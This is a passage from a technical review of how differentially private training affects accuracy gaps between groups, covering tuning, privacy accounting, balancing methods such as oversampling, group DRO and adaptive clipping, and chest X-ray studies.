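DP widened the accuracy gap most persistently on the two image datasets, which Santana de Oliveira and colleagues had not tested. They had warned that their conclusions were based only on tabular data.

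Demelius and colleagues treated a difference as real if a one-sided t-test gave a probability below 5% of seeing one at least that large by chance. They made more than 80 comparisons between non-private and untuned private models without adjusting for the number of tests, so about four would look significant even if DP had no effect. Each average also came from five cross-validation runs, any two of which shared three quarters of their training data. The tests therefore probably make small differences, such as the 0.7 points on Adult, look more certain than they are. The changes on CelebA and the digits are much too large for this to matter.

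### Results across all the settings

Demelius and colleagues compared private and non-private models across all the hundreds of configurations they had tried, not just the best ones, because two configurations with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different gaps between groups. On most datasets, the private model was most often both less accurate and less equal across groups than its non-private counterpart. In a considerable minority of configurations, it matched its counterpart in accuracy, equality or both, and occasionally it did better.

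Settings that worked well without privacy gave erratic results with it. Some produced a good private model and others a poor one with a wide gap between groups. When the researchers instead ranked private models by the accuracy they reached with privacy, the most accurate ones had similar gaps. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, higher accuracy also went with smaller gaps. Tuning for accuracy thus captured most of the available gain in fairness, and the researchers expected little more from tuning for both at once. They concluded that developers should tune private models directly, because this gives better and more predictable results, but should not expect it to remove the disparity.

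The results of DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, also depend on the hyperparameters. Esipova and colleagues, who proposed it, had tested it with one fixed set. Across the wider range, it did better than DP-SGD in most settings on Adult, CelebA and ACS Employment. On COMPAS it mostly made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and on the digits it occasionally widened the gap.

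After Demelius and colleagues tuned both DP-SGD and DPSGD-Global-Adapt, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a significantly smaller accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets. It reduced the gap from 9.3 to 8.0 points on CelebA and from 36.3 to 25.6 on the digits, but the non-private gaps were much smaller, at 5.4 and 8.8. They still consider it a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it rarely did worse.

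### Why accuracy and AUC can disagree

On Adult, untuned private training widened the accuracy gap from 11.3 to 12.0 points but left the AUC gap unchanged. On ACS Employment, it widened the AUC gap by a point, while the accuracy gap stayed below one point. A model gives each person a score and predicts "yes" for anyone above a cutoff, usually 0.5. Accuracy depends on that cutoff, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is why the two gaps changed differently.

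Suppose a group has five people, three of whom earn over $50,000. The non-private model gives the high earners scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other two 0.4 and 0.2, so it classifies all five correctly. Private training lowers every score in this group by 0.15 and leaves another group, which the model also classifies perfectly, unchanged. Only the third high earner drops below the cutoff, with a score of 0.45, so accuracy in this group falls to 80% and the accuracy gap grows from 0 to 20 points. Every high earner still ranks above every low earner, so the AUC is 1 for both groups and the AUC gap stays at 0.

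The right measure depends on how people use the model. If a bank applies one cutoff to everyone, the wider accuracy gap reflects real errors that AUC does not capture. The shift does no harm if the bank only ranks people within each group. A lower cutoff for the affected group would also correct the errors, but the bank would need to know who belongs to that group. The 2023 study could reach a more favourable conclusion than earlier work partly because it used AUC.

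### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning uses the private data repeatedly, and the chosen settings can themselves reveal something about it. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed this with a simple classifier and 40 invented data points. They tuned one setting without privacy, then added eight outliers and tuned it again. The best value changed, so anyone who saw it could infer whether the outliers were in the data. Reusing a non-private model's settings therefore leaks information too, and the stated ε of an "untuned" private model does not include that leak.

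Running every trial with DP limits the leak but does not remove it. For example, with ε = 1, one training run could produce a poor model with probability 10% on one dataset and about 27% on a neighbouring dataset. A developer who keeps the best of ten runs ends up with a poor model only if all ten are poor, which is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely on the second dataset. In the worst case, keeping the best of m runs multiplies ε by m.

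*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, gives this kind of addition as the simplest way to account for tuning. It also describes a tighter method, which treats each trial as extra passes over the data in one long run. Later passes add much less to the privacy loss than the first.

Adding up the ε of every training run gives very large totals for the searches in this literature. In the 2023 study, cross-validation used each record in four training runs at ε = 5 for each of 864 configurations, which adds up to ε = 17,280. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues instead calculated a total of 27, made up of 20 for cross-validation, 2 for the search and 5 for the final run. The 2 comes from a theorem by Papernot and Steinke that covers random search with a random number of trials. The 2023 paper describes its search as an exhaustive grid, which the theorem does not cover, so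 the total of 27 is not a sound guarantee.

Random stopping helps because a poor result might only mean that the search was short, so an observer can infer much less from it. Under the schemes that Papernot and Steinke analysed, the whole search uses two or three times the ε of a single run when δ = 0, regardless of the average number of trials. But the search may end too early to find good settings. In the version that only doubles ε, a search that averages ten trials stops after the first about 27% of the time.

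The actual leak may be much smaller than these limits. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, 2024) measured it by simulating an attacker who sees the tuned model and guesses which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The attacker's error rates give a minimum value for the true ε. In the most practical scenario, tuning DP-SGD leaked hardly more than a single training run, and even with the strongest attacker the measured leak was well below the general limit. Xiang and colleagues also proved that this limit is tight for some private algorithms and derived a better one for DP-SGD. Such audits cannot rule out a stronger attack, so a developer who needs a formal guarantee still has to account for the privacy loss from tuning.

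For this reason, a tuned private model with a stated ε of 5 and the same gaps as a non-private one can have a total privacy loss above 5. If the search doubles the privacy loss, a developer with a total budget of 5 has to run every trial at ε = 2.5, which adds more noise to each. Demelius and colleagues left tuning out of their stated ε and acknowledged the extra leakage. They expect private tuning to give similar results, because private models with similar accuracy had similar gaps, but they did not test this. Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting two budgets, one for the final training run and one for the whole process including the search.

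## Private training combined with group balancing

Tuning brings a private model closer to its non-private baseline, but the baseline often performs badly on small groups. To improve on it, developers have to change how much each group counts during training. They can draw a group's examples more often, give those examples more weight, or train for whichever group has the highest loss. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) make the best case that DP helps these methods work. Private training alone widened the gaps between groups in their experiments too, so their case is only for combining the two.

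### Why oversampling fails in large networks

Importance sampling draws minority examples more often to make up for their scarcity. It suits small models, which cannot fit every example and have to trade one group's errors against another's. A large network can fit all its training examples, after which the gradients are close to zero and drawing some examples more often changes little.

Kulynych and colleagues showed this on the hair-colour photographs, where blond men are very rare. They took a network pretrained on public data and trained it for 50 passes over these photographs, without weight decay or early stopping. The last column gives the accuracy gap on new photographs between the best and worst of the four groups formed by gender and hair colour.

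| Training method | Blond men, training photographs | Blond men, new photographs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 99% | 42% | 58 |
| SGD with oversampling | 100% | 38% | 61 |
| SGD with extra weight for small groups | 99% | 49% | 49 |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% | 71 |
| DP-SGD with oversampling | 96% | 85% | 7 |

The ordinary network had memorised the blond men in its training data, so its training accuracy did not reveal that it failed on new ones. DP-SGD did even worse on new blond men, but it also did badly on those in the training photographs. Because this failure was visible during training, oversampling could correct it, and most of the correction carried over to new people.

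Based on the sizes of the test groups, adding oversampling to DP-SGD corrected the predictions for about 550 blond people but introduced errors for about 1,300 people with other hair colours. Overall accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

### The theorem that training matches testing

The formal property behind this result is distributional generalisation. It concerns scores between 0 and 1 that depend on a model and an example, such as whether the model gets the example wrong. The property holds with tolerance t if, for every such score, the average on training examples and the average on new examples from the same population differ by at most t. Ordinary generalisation concerns only the loss.

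DP implies it, by a short argument:

1. Train a model on a dataset that contains Alice's record and compute the score on Alice. This is a training score.
2. Swap Alice's record for Bob's, where Bob comes from the same population. Train again and compute the score on Alice. This is now a test score.
3. The two datasets differ in one record, so DP keeps the probabilities of every outcome close, and the two average scores are close too.
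4. Averaging over all datasets and people gives the result.

To find the tolerance, imagine an observer who sees the model and guesses which of the two datasets produced it. Let α be the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses. DP requires α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ. Adding these gives α + β ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1). The tolerance is at most 1 − (α + β) for the best possible observer, and so

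t ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Kulynych and colleagues proved that no smaller limit holds for every private algorithm. With a negligible δ, the limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 99.9 points at ε = 8. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 100 points, so the limit at ε = 8 barely constrains the difference. These figures count replacing one record as a single change. Under the add-or-remove definition, the limits at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 rise to 10 and 76 points.

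A limit on the average over everybody would not protect a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the data, its accuracy could fall from 100% to zero and lower the average by only one percentage point. The theorem therefore has a second version that applies the same tolerance within each group that has at least one member in the training data.

Both versions describe an average over many datasets and training runs, and a single run can look quite different. Kulynych and colleagues construct an artificial learner whose classifiers always do about as well as coin flips on new data. Its training error is zero in half of runs and 100% in the other half, so training and test error match on average even though the training error is misleading in every run. A stronger version of the property limits the typical gap between the two errors in a single run. At a tolerance of 5 points, their proof of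 this version requires at least 800 records and allows a typical gap of 20 points.

At common privacy budgets, the measured gaps between training and test accuracy are much smaller than the theorem's upper bound. In the table above, the gap for blond men is 12 points under DP-SGD and 57 under ordinary SGD. The theorem covers every possible score, including those designed to detect whether a record was in the training data, and a group's accuracy is a poor way to detect this. In further runs on the same photographs, the gap for the worst-served group narrowed as ε fell.

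The theorem limits the gap between training and test error, but both errors can still be large. It is therefore compatible with the proofs that private models must fail on subpopulations with only a few records.

### The price of drawing small groups more often

The private version of oversampling is DP-IS-SGD. It follows DP-SGD except that each example z enters a batch with probability

p(z) = p̄ / (m · q_g)

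where p̄ is the normal sampling rate, m is the number of groups and q_g is the share of the data that comes from the example's group. Every group then supplies the same number of examples to a batch on average. This corrects the imbalance in numbers, which clipping leaves alone.

With balanced batches and four groups, a member of a group that makes up 1% of the data is sampled 1/(4 × 0.01) = 25 times as often as under DP-SGD. Each appearance in a batch can reveal a little about that person, and the DP guarantee has to hold for whoever is sampled most often. Kulynych and colleagues proved that the standard accounting remains valid if a developer enters the highest sampling rate in place of the usual one. Because ε grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, keeping the same ε takes roughly 25 times as much noise. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*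 (2025) derives the same rule for balanced batches in private data generation, setting the noise for the smallest group.

The stated ε overstates the privacy loss for large groups. In the hair-colour data, non-blond women enter batches 0.57 times as often as under DP-SGD, so their protection is stronger than the guarantee requires. Blond men enter 29 times as often, which makes the model fairer to them but weakens their privacy protection. Computing the privacy loss separately for each person would show these differences more precisely, but Kulynych and colleagues leave that to future work.

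The sampling rates follow from the group sizes and go a long way towards explaining the results on three image datasets.

| Dataset | Groups | Smallest group's share | Increase in its sampling rate | Result of adding oversampling to DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 4 | 0.85% | 29 times | Gap 40 to 60 points narrower, overall accuracy about 8 points lower |
| UTKFace (faces) | 10 | 3.3% | 3 times | Similar gap |
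| iNaturalist (species) | 13 | 0.06% | 137 times | Narrower gap, much lower overall accuracy |

The CelebA figures hold at ε between 2 and 12. In UTKFace, whose groups combine gender and race, the largest group is only seven times the size of the smallest, so there was little imbalance to correct. The paper's main text lists UTKFace among the improvements, but its appendix explains why the gap was similar. The groups in iNaturalist are far more unequal. The smallest, the protozoa, has 309 of the 550,000 photographs, and the noise needed to protect pictures that appear 137 times as often as normal harms every other group.

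DP-IS-SGD therefore works best when a group is moderately scarce. It requires a group label for each training example, and it assumes that each group's share of the data is public or that a developer estimates it privately.

### Training for the worst-served group

The objective of group DRO, written as a formula, is:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g)

Hansen and colleagues trained models with ordinary training and with group DRO, each without DP and at ε of about 10, 5 and 1. Besides the task using the hair-colour photographs, the models sorted blog posts into technology or arts, sorted British and American product reviews from Trustpilot by sentiment, and predicted how much a company's share price would fluctuate from recordings of its earnings calls. Groups depended on gender for the photographs and calls, and on gender and age for the texts. The table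 compares results without DP to those at ε of about 1. The photographs are scored by accuracy and the texts by F1, which combines precision and recall, both out of 100. The calls are scored by squared error, for which lower is better.

| Task | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, group DRO | Overall score, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 55.6 → 77.0 | 51.4 → 5.6 | 95.3 → 87.3 |
| Blog topics | 10.8 → 13.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 69.2 → 63.0 |
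| British reviews | 1.8 → 3.7 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 93.1 → 82.0 |
| American reviews | 5.5 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 2.1 | 89.9 → 34.2 |
| Earnings calls (error) | 0.302 → 0.573 | 0.221 → 0.421 | 0.814 → 0.833 |

Under ordinary training, the strictest privacy setting widened the gap between groups on all five datasets. Under group DRO, it narrowed the gap on four, the result Hansen and colleagues emphasise, but only one of the four is convincing. The changes on blogs and British reviews are smaller than the variation between training runs. On American reviews, the model had collapsed to an F1 of 34, so the gap is narrow because the model performs poorly overall. At the two looser privacy budgets, where that model performed somewhat better, its gap was 7.8 and 11.8 points, wider than without DP.

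On the hair-colour task, the worst-served group's accuracy was at least 33 points higher at the strictest privacy budget than without DP, while overall accuracy was eight points lower. At that budget, overall accuracy was 87.3% and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 5.6 points. The best-served group cannot score below the overall average, so the worst-served group scored at least 81.7%. Without DP, the gap was 51.4 points, so the worst-served group scored at most 48.6%.

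How much of this gain comes from DP depends on the non-private baseline. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues had earlier shown that group DRO needs heavy regularisation in large networks, because once a network fits every training example perfectly, no group has training error left to reduce. Hansen and colleagues used only light regularisation, and their non-private group DRO hardly improved on ordinary training. When Kulynych and colleagues ran group DRO on the same photographs without DP, but with tuned weight decay and early stopping, the worst-served group reached 84.5%. DP seems to have supplied regularisation that Hansen and colleagues' baseline lacked.

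The earnings calls were the exception. The model trained on them was the only one that started without public pretraining and the only one that predicted a quantity instead of a category. It learned from 559 recordings, and women made up 12.3% of the speakers. Group DRO still gave narrower gaps than ordinary training at every privacy budget, but private training widened the gap under both methods.

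Group DRO also complicates the privacy guarantee because it weights groups by their losses. One person's record contributes its own gradient and can also change the weight of other people's gradients, so a formal proof has to account for both effects. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) describes itself as the first formal study of this kind of training under (ε, δ)-DP.

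### Changing the clipping rule

DP-SGD without balancing performs poorly on small groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 20.4% on digits with a scarce class and 16.7% on CelebA. On a bank fraud dataset it was 0.9%, because the model classified almost every transaction as legitimate.

Multiplying an underrepresented group's loss by ten does not give the group more weight in private training, as Tian, Fan and colleagues point out in *INO-SGD* (2026). The gradients become ten times as long, but clipping shortens them to the same bound as before. Applying the weight after clipping does work, but one record can then move the model ten times as far, so the noise has to grow tenfold to keep the same privacy guarantee.

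Xu and colleagues tried weighting after clipping as a baseline. With 500 images of the digit 8 among 54,649 digits in ten classes, each 8 gets a weight of about 11, and the noise grows in proportion. Private training with these weights lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on both the 2s and the 8s, and the loss on the 2s was more than twice that under plain DP-SGD. On Dutch census records with three men for every woman, the weights overcorrected. Accuracy for women rose 2.5 points above the non-private model's, and accuracy for men fell 14.2 points.

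Their preferred method, DPSGD-F, gives each group its own clipping bound. At every step it

1. counts, for each group, how many gradients are longer than a base bound C₀, and adds noise to the counts;
2. sets the group's bound to C₀ · (1 + r), where r is the share of the group's gradients above C₀ divided by the same share for the whole batch;
3. clips each gradient to its group's bound;
4. adds noise in proportion to the largest of the bounds.

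A group with typical gradients gets a clipping bound of 2C₀, and a group with unusually large gradients gets a higher one. The counts don't need to be precise, so they can have ten times as much relative noise as the gradients and use only about 0.01 of the ε. People in groups with lower bounds get stronger privacy than the stated ε guarantees, because the noise is large compared with what they can contribute.

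At ε = 6.55, DPSGD-F lost 2.8 points on the 2s and 4.3 on the scarce 8s, while DP-SGD with the same base bound lost 7.1 and 68.1. A larger bound alone does not explain the improvement, because DP-SGD with a bound of 3 for everyone, close to the largest group bound in the DPSGD-F run, still lost 20.1 points on the 8s. On census records, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 2.9 for men in the Adult data and from 24.0 to 4.4 for the scarce Dutch women. The method helps whichever group has the long gradients, which in the Adult data is the larger group.

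The rule for the bounds can set a bound much higher than necessary. In the earlier example, with a base bound of 1, all 50 minority gradients (length 4) are above the bound and none of the 950 majority gradients (length 0.5) are. The ratio r is therefore 20, and the minority's bound becomes 21. No gradient is that long, so none is clipped, but the noise is 21 times as large as before. This may be one reason why Kulynych and colleagues could not get good results from DPSGD-F on images.

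They compared it with DP-IS-SGD on the Adult data, using a simple classifier at ε of about 0.7. The four groups are the combinations of sex and income above or below $50,000.

| Method | Gap between groups (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, no privacy | 66.0 | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 85.2 | 80.2% |
| DPSGD-F | 65.7 | 83.2% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 24.6 | 76.6% |

DPSGD-F removed the harm that private training had added but left the bias of the non-private model in place. Oversampling reduced bias well below that level but lowered overall accuracy by seven points. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 75.5% of the time on this test data. That model would misclassify every high earner, leaving a 100-point gap in accuracy between low and high earners.

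### Scaling every gradient alike

DPSGD-Global-Adapt is designed to reduce the change in the update's direction, which Esipova and colleagues consider the main cause of disparate impact. It sets a limit Z that most gradients should not exceed, multiplies all gradients up to length Z by C₀/Z, and shrinks the few longer ones to length C₀. After each step, the algorithm makes a noisy count of the gradients near or above Z, then raises Z if there are many and lowers it if there are few. An earlier algorithm, DPSGD-Global, discarded gradients longer than a fixed Z, which can remove examples from a minority group on which the model performs poorly.

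With the same 950 majority and 50 minority gradients, C₀ = 1 and Z = 4, the majority's total length shrinks from 475 to about 119 and the minority's from 200 to 50. The minority's share is 29.6%, the same as before clipping. The minority's total is also 50 under ordinary clipping, so its share recovers because the majority's total is a quarter of what it was. The noise does not shrink, so a larger Z makes both groups' gradients smaller relative to the noise.

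Even so, the method raised accuracy for both groups when Esipova and colleagues trained a small network to classify gender from celebrity photographs at ε = 2.49. Glasses appear in 12% of the men's pictures and 2% of the women's, and people who wear them are harder to classify.

| Method | Accuracy without glasses | Accuracy with glasses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.8% | 89.7% | 6.1 |
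| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% | 12.5 |
| DPSGD-F | 91.8% | 79.7% | 12.1 |
| DPSGD-Global | 93.1% | 82.5% | 10.6 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 94.2% | 84.5% | 9.7 |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the gap was still more than 1.5 times as wide as without privacy. On the scarce 8s, it reached 66% accuracy, compared with 62% for DPSGD-Global and 59% for DPSGD-F. A later retest by Demelius and colleagues found that this advantage depends on the training settings. DPSGD-Global-Adapt needs no group labels, which developers may be unable or forbidden to collect. Esipova and colleagues warn that it does not remove bias already present in the non-private model.

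### When people choose different privacy budgets

Tian and colleagues study an imbalance that arises even when all groups are the same size. Under individualised DP, each person sets their own privacy budget, ε. Patients with a stigmatised disease may ask for strong privacy while healthy people accept weak privacy. The standard algorithms give these patients stronger privacy by sampling their records less often or clipping their gradients more tightly, so the model learns less about the disease.

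They express the conflict between two groups in a condition. Both groups' losses should fall in a small step if

1 + cos φ · (q₂ n₂ C₂) / (q₁ n₁ C₁) > ς

where q is the sampling rate, n the number of records, C the clipping bound, φ the angle between the groups' combined gradients, and ς a small positive number that depends on the problem. If the groups pull apart at 120 degrees, cos φ is −0.5. With equal numbers and rates but a bound four times as large for group 2, the left side is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and group 1's loss may rise. A fourfold difference in group size would have the same effect, so the condition covers ordinary group imbalance as well. It also shows why oversampling is no solution here, since it would use more of the privacy of the people who asked to give up least.

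INO-SGD instead reduces the weight of the examples that the model already handles well. It sorts the batch by loss, keeps the high-loss gradients whole and tapers the weights at the low-loss end. Keeping only the hardest examples would break the privacy guarantee, because one new record could push another out of the selection, changing the update twice. The taper avoids this. Suppose six gradients, each with a bound of 1, have weights of 1, 1, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. If a new record arrives in fourth place, the weights become 1, 1, 1, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The old third record gains 0.125, the new one gets 0.875, and the records below it keep their weights. The weights change by exactly 1 in total, which is what the new record's bound allows.

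In tests on digits and small photographs, each data owner held different classes. INO-SGD improved accuracy by about 10 points on the classes held by owners with the strictest privacy, using the same privacy budget as the standard method. Overall accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On the photograph datasets, which have ten or a hundred classes, classes with strict budgets gained the most and those with loose budgets lost some recall. In the harder tasks, the privacy budget ran out while the classes with strict budgets were still in the early phase of training, when their accuracy stalls or drops.

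These tests are only indirect evidence about group imbalance, because their training sets did not have scarce groups. INO-SGD should partly carry over to imbalanced data, because a scarce group usually has high losses too. But mislabelled examples also have high losses, and the weights in INO-SGD depend on the size of the loss whatever its cause.

### What DP adds beyond regularisation

If private training helps balancing methods by preventing memorisation, other ways of preventing memorisation should help them too. Kulynych and colleagues tested this in settings where privacy was not required. They combined oversampling with weight decay (which penalises large parameters), gradient noise without clipping, or DP-SGD's clipping and noise together. They also tried giving small groups more weight and using group DRO. Two of the five datasets are text: CivilComments (online comments that may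 be toxic) and MNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no balancing | 73.0 | 86.3 | 41.8 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| Oversampling, weight decay | 82.4 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| Oversampling, noise only | 84.9 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
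| Oversampling, clipping and noise | 86.0 | 82.5 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
| Extra weights, weight decay | 89.0 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO, weight decay | 84.5 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 |

Oversampling gave higher worst-group accuracy with clipping and noise than with weight decay on three datasets and lower on two, including iNaturalist, where it was 19 points lower. Using noise without clipping gave about the same results as using both, except on iNaturalist, where it did far better. A method with weight decay had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods compared on CelebA, UTKFace and MNLI. Oversampling with noise alone was best on CivilComments and, by less than half a point, on iNaturalist. On CelebA, weight decay and shorter training also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group, as a smaller ε did.

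The differences between the leading methods are mostly too small to rank them. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test data, so an accuracy near 86% has a margin of error of about five points. The validation data, used to choose the settings, has 182 blond men, and Kulynych and colleagues saw validation and test accuracy differ by up to five points.

The row with clipping and noise is also weak evidence about privacy. Its noise level was tuned, with values as low as a thousandth of the clipping bound on faces and text, and at most a ten-thousandth on iNaturalist. Private training normally uses noise about as large as the bound. A model trained with a thousandth of that or less has practically no privacy guarantee. The noise on iNaturalist was negligible, so the 19-point loss there probably comes from clipping, the part of DP-SGD that most distorts a small group's influence.

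Hansen and colleagues explain their results with the same analogy, citing Christopher Bishop's 1995 theorem that training with noise is equivalent to a form of weight decay. The theorem supports the analogy only loosely, because Bishop adds noise to the inputs, while DP-SGD adds it to the gradients.

Unlike ordinary regularisers, differential privacy comes with a proof that limits the gap between results on training data and on new data, for every group and every score, without a check on new data. At ε = 0.1, the proof keeps the average gap within 5 points, but the privacy budgets reported for the balancing experiments range from about 0.7 to 12. At those budgets, a developer still has to measure each group's accuracy on people the model has not seen.

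## Pretrained models, medical images and privacy risk by group

Most of the private models described so far were small, and many started from random parameters. A developer today would more often take a large model pretrained on public data and fine-tune it on the sensitive records in much bigger batches. If small groups are harmed mainly because noise hides what their few examples have in common, this approach should reduce the harm.

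### What more data and pretraining change

Under DP-SGD, a group's signal depends on how many of its records enter each batch, while the noise stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains on 14,000 X-rays in batches of 256, so that each image has a 1.8% chance of entering a batch. A group with 1% of the images has 140 records and supplies two or three per batch. With 224,000 X-rays, the hospital can use batches of 4,096 at the same sampling rate. The group, still 1% of the data, then has 2,240 records and supplies about 41 per batch. The noise multiplier, the number of updates and ε do not change, so the group's combined gradient can be 16 times as large relative to the noise.

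More data does not stop clipping from turning the update towards the majority, so some harm could remain in a dataset of any size.

Public pretraining helps because a network that already recognises edges, textures and shapes needs fewer updates to learn a new task, so a developer can add less noise to each update for the same ε. The model also has less to learn from a small group's examples, because it only has to learn how to use features it already has.

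### Chest X-rays and a model pretrained on photographs

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence that the harm can fade, in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000), to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They used batches of 4,096 and kept a running average of the parameters, which smooths out some of the noise. At ε = 1, training on CheXpert took only 375 updates.

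The table gives the AUC on each collection, out of 100.

| Model | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result without privacy | 93.0 | 84.0 |
| Same pretrained model, fine-tuned without privacy | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 1 | 86.3 | 76.4 |

Berrada and colleagues measured each group's gap by subtracting its AUC from the AUC for all patients, then averaged the gap over 20 training runs. On MIMIC-CXR they compared groups by sex, age, race and type of health insurance, and by combinations of sex with age or race. At ε = 8, the difference between the private and non-private models' gaps averaged about zero whatever the group's size, although it varied more for small groups.

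Results for the largest gaps were more mixed. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gaps by age and insurance were narrower for the private models than for the non-private one, but those by race and sex were wider. On CheXpert, which records only age and sex, the private models had the narrower gaps. This gives some support to the claim that DP reduces bias, but the private models were also slightly less accurate overall, and Berrada and colleagues claim only that accurate private training need not widen gaps. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gaps grew again as ε fell from 8 to 0.5.

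They measured only AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff above which a model reports a disease. Earlier research they cite found that ordinary chest X-ray models miss more disease in Black and Hispanic patients and in those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Private training could make such errors more or less common without changing the AUC. The privacy guarantee also covers single images rather than patients, who may have several images.

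### Equal accuracy and the 500 cats

Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With equally sized classes, their non-private network reached 93% accuracy and their private one 81% at ε = 8. The private network had wider accuracy gaps between classes than the 93% network, but about the same gaps as a non-private network whose training they stopped early, at 80% accuracy. They conclude that the apparent conflict between privacy and fairness is really a conflict between privacy and accuracy.

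That conclusion is useful only where a developer can recover the lost accuracy, as with the pretrained X-ray models. Nobody training without privacy would choose to stop at 80%, so people in the worst-served class lose the whole difference between the private network and the 93% network.

They then cut the number of cats, the hardest class for their models, to 50%, 25% and 10% of the original. At 50% and 25%, private networks did about as well on cats as non-private networks with the same overall accuracy. At 10%, or about 500 cats, the private network still classified about 75% of all pictures correctly but never predicted "cat". The pattern was similar for cars, an easy class. Private training did no extra harm at 50% or 25%, but at 10% the private network was much less accurate on cars than a non-private network with the same overall accuracy.

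In these runs, the extra harm began between about 1,100 and 500 pictures. Berrada and colleagues warn that this point depends on the dataset and the class, and that they cannot predict it for real data.

Private training also made the accuracy gaps between classes less stable. Across 50 networks for each ε, accuracy on single classes varied so much that it was unclear which class was worst. Some networks labelled too many animals as dogs and so missed cats, while others did the reverse. Non-private networks of similar accuracy varied much less. Averaging the parameters during training removed much of the variation. The ranking of classes also depended on ε. Networks did worse on deer than on dogs below ε = 4, and worse on dogs above it. A gap measured on one private model at one privacy budget may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in another.

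### X-rays from one hospital

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) found a similarly small effect using 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Radiologists had labelled each image for eight findings. The network was small, with 4.9 million parameters, and its batches held only 128 images. However, the researchers had pretrained it on about 210,000 public chest X-rays, which resemble the private data far more than photographs do.

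The table gives the average AUC over the eight findings. The last column is the difference between the youngest and oldest patients.

| ε | All | Men | Women | Under 30 | 80 and over | Age gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 3.5 |
| 7.89 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 85.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.06 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.29 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 5.2 |

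The gap between men and women stayed at about one point or less. The age gap was 0.6 to 1.7 points wider at all six privacy budgets than without privacy. These changes are small next to the spread of about 4 points that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report for each figure. They also compared each group's accuracy with everyone else's. They call this the statistical parity difference, a name other researchers use for a difference in the rate of positive predictions. Without privacy, accuracy for patients under 30 was 4.0 points higher than for everyone else, and at ε = 0.29 it was 7.1 points higher.

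Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with 2.8% of the training images. The private model performed best on them, probably because young patients cooperate better during the X-ray and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their images easier to read. A later review cites this as a case of an underrepresented group benefiting from stronger privacy. But the group's AUC fell by five points, and the group gained only relative to older patients, whose AUC fell more.

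Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the loss from private training depends more on the difficulty of a diagnosis than on the number of examples. Across the eight findings, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06) and tended to be larger where the non-private model was already weak (a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value). With only eight findings, however, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Even the rarest finding appeared in 2,602 of the 39,809 test images, so the data could not show what happens to a condition with a few hundred examples.

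The guarantee again covers single images. Patients averaged more than four images each, and the guarantee for a patient with four is about 4ε, which is 1.2 at the strictest privacy budget and 32 at the loosest.

The same study included a much smaller dataset of 1,625 abdominal scans, one per patient, with pancreatic cancer in about half. The network had no pretraining. Its AUC was 99.7 without privacy, 99.3 at ε = 8 and 86.8 at ε = 0.29. At ε = 0.29, large age differences also appeared. Accuracy was 9.0 points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for everyone else, and 9.5 points lower for the third-youngest quarter. Without privacy, each quarter's accuracy was within two points of everyone else's. The exact figures are uncertain because each quarter had only about 80 test patients, but strict privacy clearly did more damage on this small dataset than it did with 150,000 images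 and a pretrained network.

### Smaller and harder medical datasets

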